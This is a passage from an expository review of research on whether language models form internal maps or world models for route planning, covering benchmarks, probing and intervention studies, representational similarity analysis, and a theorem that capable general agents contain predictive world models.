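*Thinking on Maps* also found that the model with the best knowledge of a map was not the best at planning on it. With one exploration strategy, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall accuracy, at about 79%, but planned only 62% of paths correctly, compared with 73% for Qwen-3 and 23% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When models receive a complete map in text, newer ones do better. According to *Before We Trust Them* (2026), GPT-5 found valid routes, including several different ones on the same map, while the older GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash failed as the maps became more complex. The test did not require the shortest route.

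Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) are more sceptical. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, they ran each plan one action at a time until an action broke the rules. On average, only 3.55 actions per plan were possible, although the shortest correct plans averaged 9.47. In 58.3% of the invalid plans, the first action was illegal. They found no clear evidence that the models tracked the changing state of the world. Their figures are averages over several models, so they do not rule out state tracking in the best ones, whose valid plans of hundreds of steps would be hard to produce without it.

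### Maps written out in words

Reasoning in writing lets a model build its map in the text instead of finding the whole route in one pass through its layers. For example, it might write that from (0, 0), moving right leads to (1, 0) and moving up leads to (0, 1). It can then attend to these words when it writes the next line, about the places reachable from (1, 0). Each line requires only a single link, and the text keeps a record of every place reached so far. Models that mostly store links and combine them when a question requires it, as Qin and colleagues found, therefore don't have to combine them all at once.

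In *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write out such maps. Each problem described a grid with a start, a goal and obstacles, and had exactly one valid path. Before giving its route, the model listed the possible moves from each place and where they led. When the goal appeared in the list, it traced the links back to the start. In some versions, it worked from the goal towards the start instead.

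Kim and colleagues trained the model on 50,000 grids of up to 10×10 and tested it on grids of up to 20×20. Versions trained to give only the route, or to write out only the steps of the correct path, failed on grids larger than those in training. The performance of versions trained to write the full map declined more slowly. They still succeeded more than 40% of the time on problems with a complexity of 25 by the researchers' measure, compared with a maximum of 15 in training. Writing the map takes a lot of computation on large grids, because a 20×20 grid has four times as many places to list as a 10×10 grid. Asking a model to write such a map without training it to do so did not work.

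Newer models can write useful maps without this special training. In *Theory of Space* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrote out its map of an unfamiliar environment turn by turn as it explored, and did noticeably better exploring through text than through images. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning when the names in a problem were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

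Worked examples can also improve route planning. *GridRoute* (2025) tested the language model DeepSeek-V3 on 30×30 grids. The model found the best route 10% of the time when it answered directly, 53% when it reasoned in writing, and 67% when the prompt included a few worked examples. With the examples, it took less than half as long as with written reasoning.

If a model writes out its map after the prompt, it might plan well even though RSA finds no layout in its hidden states at the end of the prompt. Researchers can test a written map more easily than a hidden one, by deleting a link from the text and checking whether the model changes its route. If the route stays the same, the model may have chosen it before writing the map or not be using the map at all.

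### Spatial information that fades

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for spatial information in models that had to answer without written reasoning. It tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B in English, Chinese and Arabic on three kinds of multiple-choice problem. The first required combining relations, such as "A is left of B" and "B is above C". The second required tracking which way someone faced after a series of turns. The third required following instructions to move, rotate or reflect a point and then giving its final coordinates.

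In English, linear probes on the further-trained version of Qwen predicted relative positions with an R² of 0.37 and final coordinates with an R² of 0.40. (The paper's text gives about 0.25 for the coordinates in one place, but its table and a figure caption give 0.40.) The probes could not predict the direction someone faced. Both R² scores are modest compared with the roughly 0.93 that Baumgartner and colleagues reported for a small transformer trained only on walks through grids.

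How well a probe could decode positions also had little to do with how accurately the model answered. Llama and Qwen had nearly equal probe scores in English (0.38 and 0.39), but Qwen answered 49% of the relation questions and 62% of the coordinate questions correctly, while Llama answered only 4% and 2%. Llama's accuracy was far below chance, so its main problem may have been failing to answer in the required format.

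To test whether Qwen used the position information in its hidden states, An and colleagues replaced those states in the coordinates task with ones that encoded a different position. The model's answers moved towards those the new position implied. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and minimal in the final layers.

They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. Between 3% and 5% of the features responded selectively to spatial information. Removing the most important of these lowered accuracy by 14.5% on the coordinates task, while removing other features made almost no difference. Removing spatial features also lowered accuracy by 29% on the task about turns, but this is hard to interpret because the models were close to guessing on it and the probes found no information about direction.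 Only 12% to 18% of the spatial features were shared between tasks, so the models seem to have no single map for all three.

An and colleagues argue that spatial information is only weakly integrated into the models' decisions, partly because the probe scores fell sharply in the last layers. The low accuracy of the answers is stronger evidence that the models use the information poorly, because a model no longer needs the layout once it has worked out its answer. Baumgartner and colleagues' random-walk model also lost its map in the last two layers, and it navigated very well. The probe scores also didn't fade in the same way in every model An and colleagues tested. In the original version of Qwen, the scores for positions peaked in layer 31, later than in any of the others. Their study did not include planning, and larger models or written reasoning might give different results.

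### Grouping by structure or by action

RSA can help show whether a model represents the layout of a maze or only what to do in it. Halvagal and colleagues simulated a maze based on one that other researchers had built for mice, with six left-or-right choices on the way to the goal. The network that estimated rewards grouped positions in the maze by symmetry, while the network that learned actions grouped them by the best action to take.

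Only about 1.5% of pairs of positions belonged to both groupings, so the researchers could tell them apart. They also trained a third network that estimated rewards but, like the action-learning network, learned only from its own current behaviour. This third network grouped positions by symmetry, so what the networks learned to predict mattered more than how they collected their experience.

Grouping positions by structure may help a network reuse what it has learned. Halvagal and colleagues trained networks on one of three Atari games and then moved them to another. Networks using the reward-estimating method improved in five of the six transfers, though one gain was negligible, and did much worse in the sixth, where the direction of the game's symmetry changed. Networks using the action-learning method improved in only one. The researchers regard the link between grouping and transfer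 as a correlation, because they did not change a network's grouping to test whether transfer changed too.

They then gave a smaller version of the maze, a tree of 15 numbered places, to the language model Qwen2.5-72B. They described the tree in six ways, including a drawing made of text characters and a shuffled list of links, and recorded the model's hidden states just after the prompt named the starting place. Places that shared a best action had similar hidden states in every format. The hidden states of symmetrical places were clearly more alike than those of other places at the same depth only when the prompt contained the drawing or, to a lesser extent, listed the links in order.

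The grouping by action suggests that Qwen had computed something about its next move before it began to answer, but it doesn't show how. Places that call for the same move could have similar hidden states because Qwen used a map or because it applied a simple rule. The grouping by symmetry is closer to a map, but the drawing may have produced it directly by putting corresponding places in similar positions on the page. Halvagal and colleagues did not intervene on Qwen's hidden states, so their results don't show whether either grouping affected the route.

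### Must a capable planner contain a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training. This model gives the probability of each possible next state after an action.

The proof makes several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from any other, and its rules never change. The agent can see the current state, has at least two actions and does not choose at random. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent must satisfy

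P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success for the best possible agent),

where δ is its allowed failure rate. At δ = 0 the agent is perfect, and at δ = 0.9 it needs to do only a tenth as well as the best agent.

In the proof, a researcher learns about the environment from the agent's choices. Suppose a stiff door opens 70% of the time when pushed, and the researcher wants to find this number. The researcher gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: turn left first and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or turn right first and then have it open more than k times.

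The agent cannot influence the door, so it does best by choosing the more likely outcome. At k = 6, the chance of at most six openings is 0.35, so a perfect agent turns right. At k = 7, the chance of at most seven openings is 0.62, so it turns left. From this switch, the researcher can infer that the door typically opens about seven times in ten. The researcher can repeat this for every state and action to reconstruct the rules of the environment without looking inside the agent.

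An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong point, but the error has a limit:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate. For the stiff door and an agent with δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is 0.22 when n is 11 and 0.022 when n is 1,001. Even with δ = 0.9, the largest error is only about 0.065 when n is 1,001. An agent that fails often can therefore still reveal an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

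Richens and colleagues prove that, by contrast, nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from the choices of an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, even if the agent is perfect. The theorem therefore supports the view that success on long plans is better evidence of a world model than success on single steps.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random, as language models usually do. For random agents, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between left and right would always do at least half as well as the best agent on the choices in the proof, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

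### Why a recoverable model need not be a map

Current language models may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires competence on every goal in a suitable set, but many models are good at some tasks and poor at similar ones. For example, the taxi models that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest routes often failed after a few unexpected turns. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent is incompetent at some goals, a different model of the world can account for its behaviour equally well, so behaviour alone is not enough to identify the true model.

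In practice, the method may work even when agents are not fully competent. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model was low and fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals. However, a low average error does not guarantee that any particular link is right, and a language model's environment is far larger.

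The method also gives its results in terms of states the researcher defined in advance. *Math for AI safety* (2026) asks whose concepts a recovered model would use, and whether two systems that make identical predictions must have internal variables that can be translated into each other. If such a translation need not exist, a researcher could recover an accurate street map from a model that represents the city quite differently.

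Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves only that an agent's behaviour contains a world model. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous lookup table could produce the same behaviour. For Vafa and colleagues' map of Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections, a table listing the best next turn for every start and destination would need about 21 million entries. It would give correct directions even after a wrong turn, because the driver could look up the next turn from any intersection. A researcher could reconstruct many of the streets from its answers. But if each entry had an arbitrary code, the distances between the codes would be unrelated to distances in Manhattan, and RSA would find no map.

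If a street closed, a table of stored routes would need a correction to every route that used that street, whereas a planner with a map could remove one link and search again. Success on tests that change links, like those in CogEval, is therefore better evidence of a map than success at finding routes through a fixed city. Such success still cannot show where the map is, since a model could keep it in its hidden states or write it out as it reasons.

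A model can also have a map that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might learn an accurate world model but plan badly with it, so their method could miss a model that a probe would find. Beckmann and colleagues studied a similar case, a taxi model that kept track of its location but still made illegal turns on some long routes.
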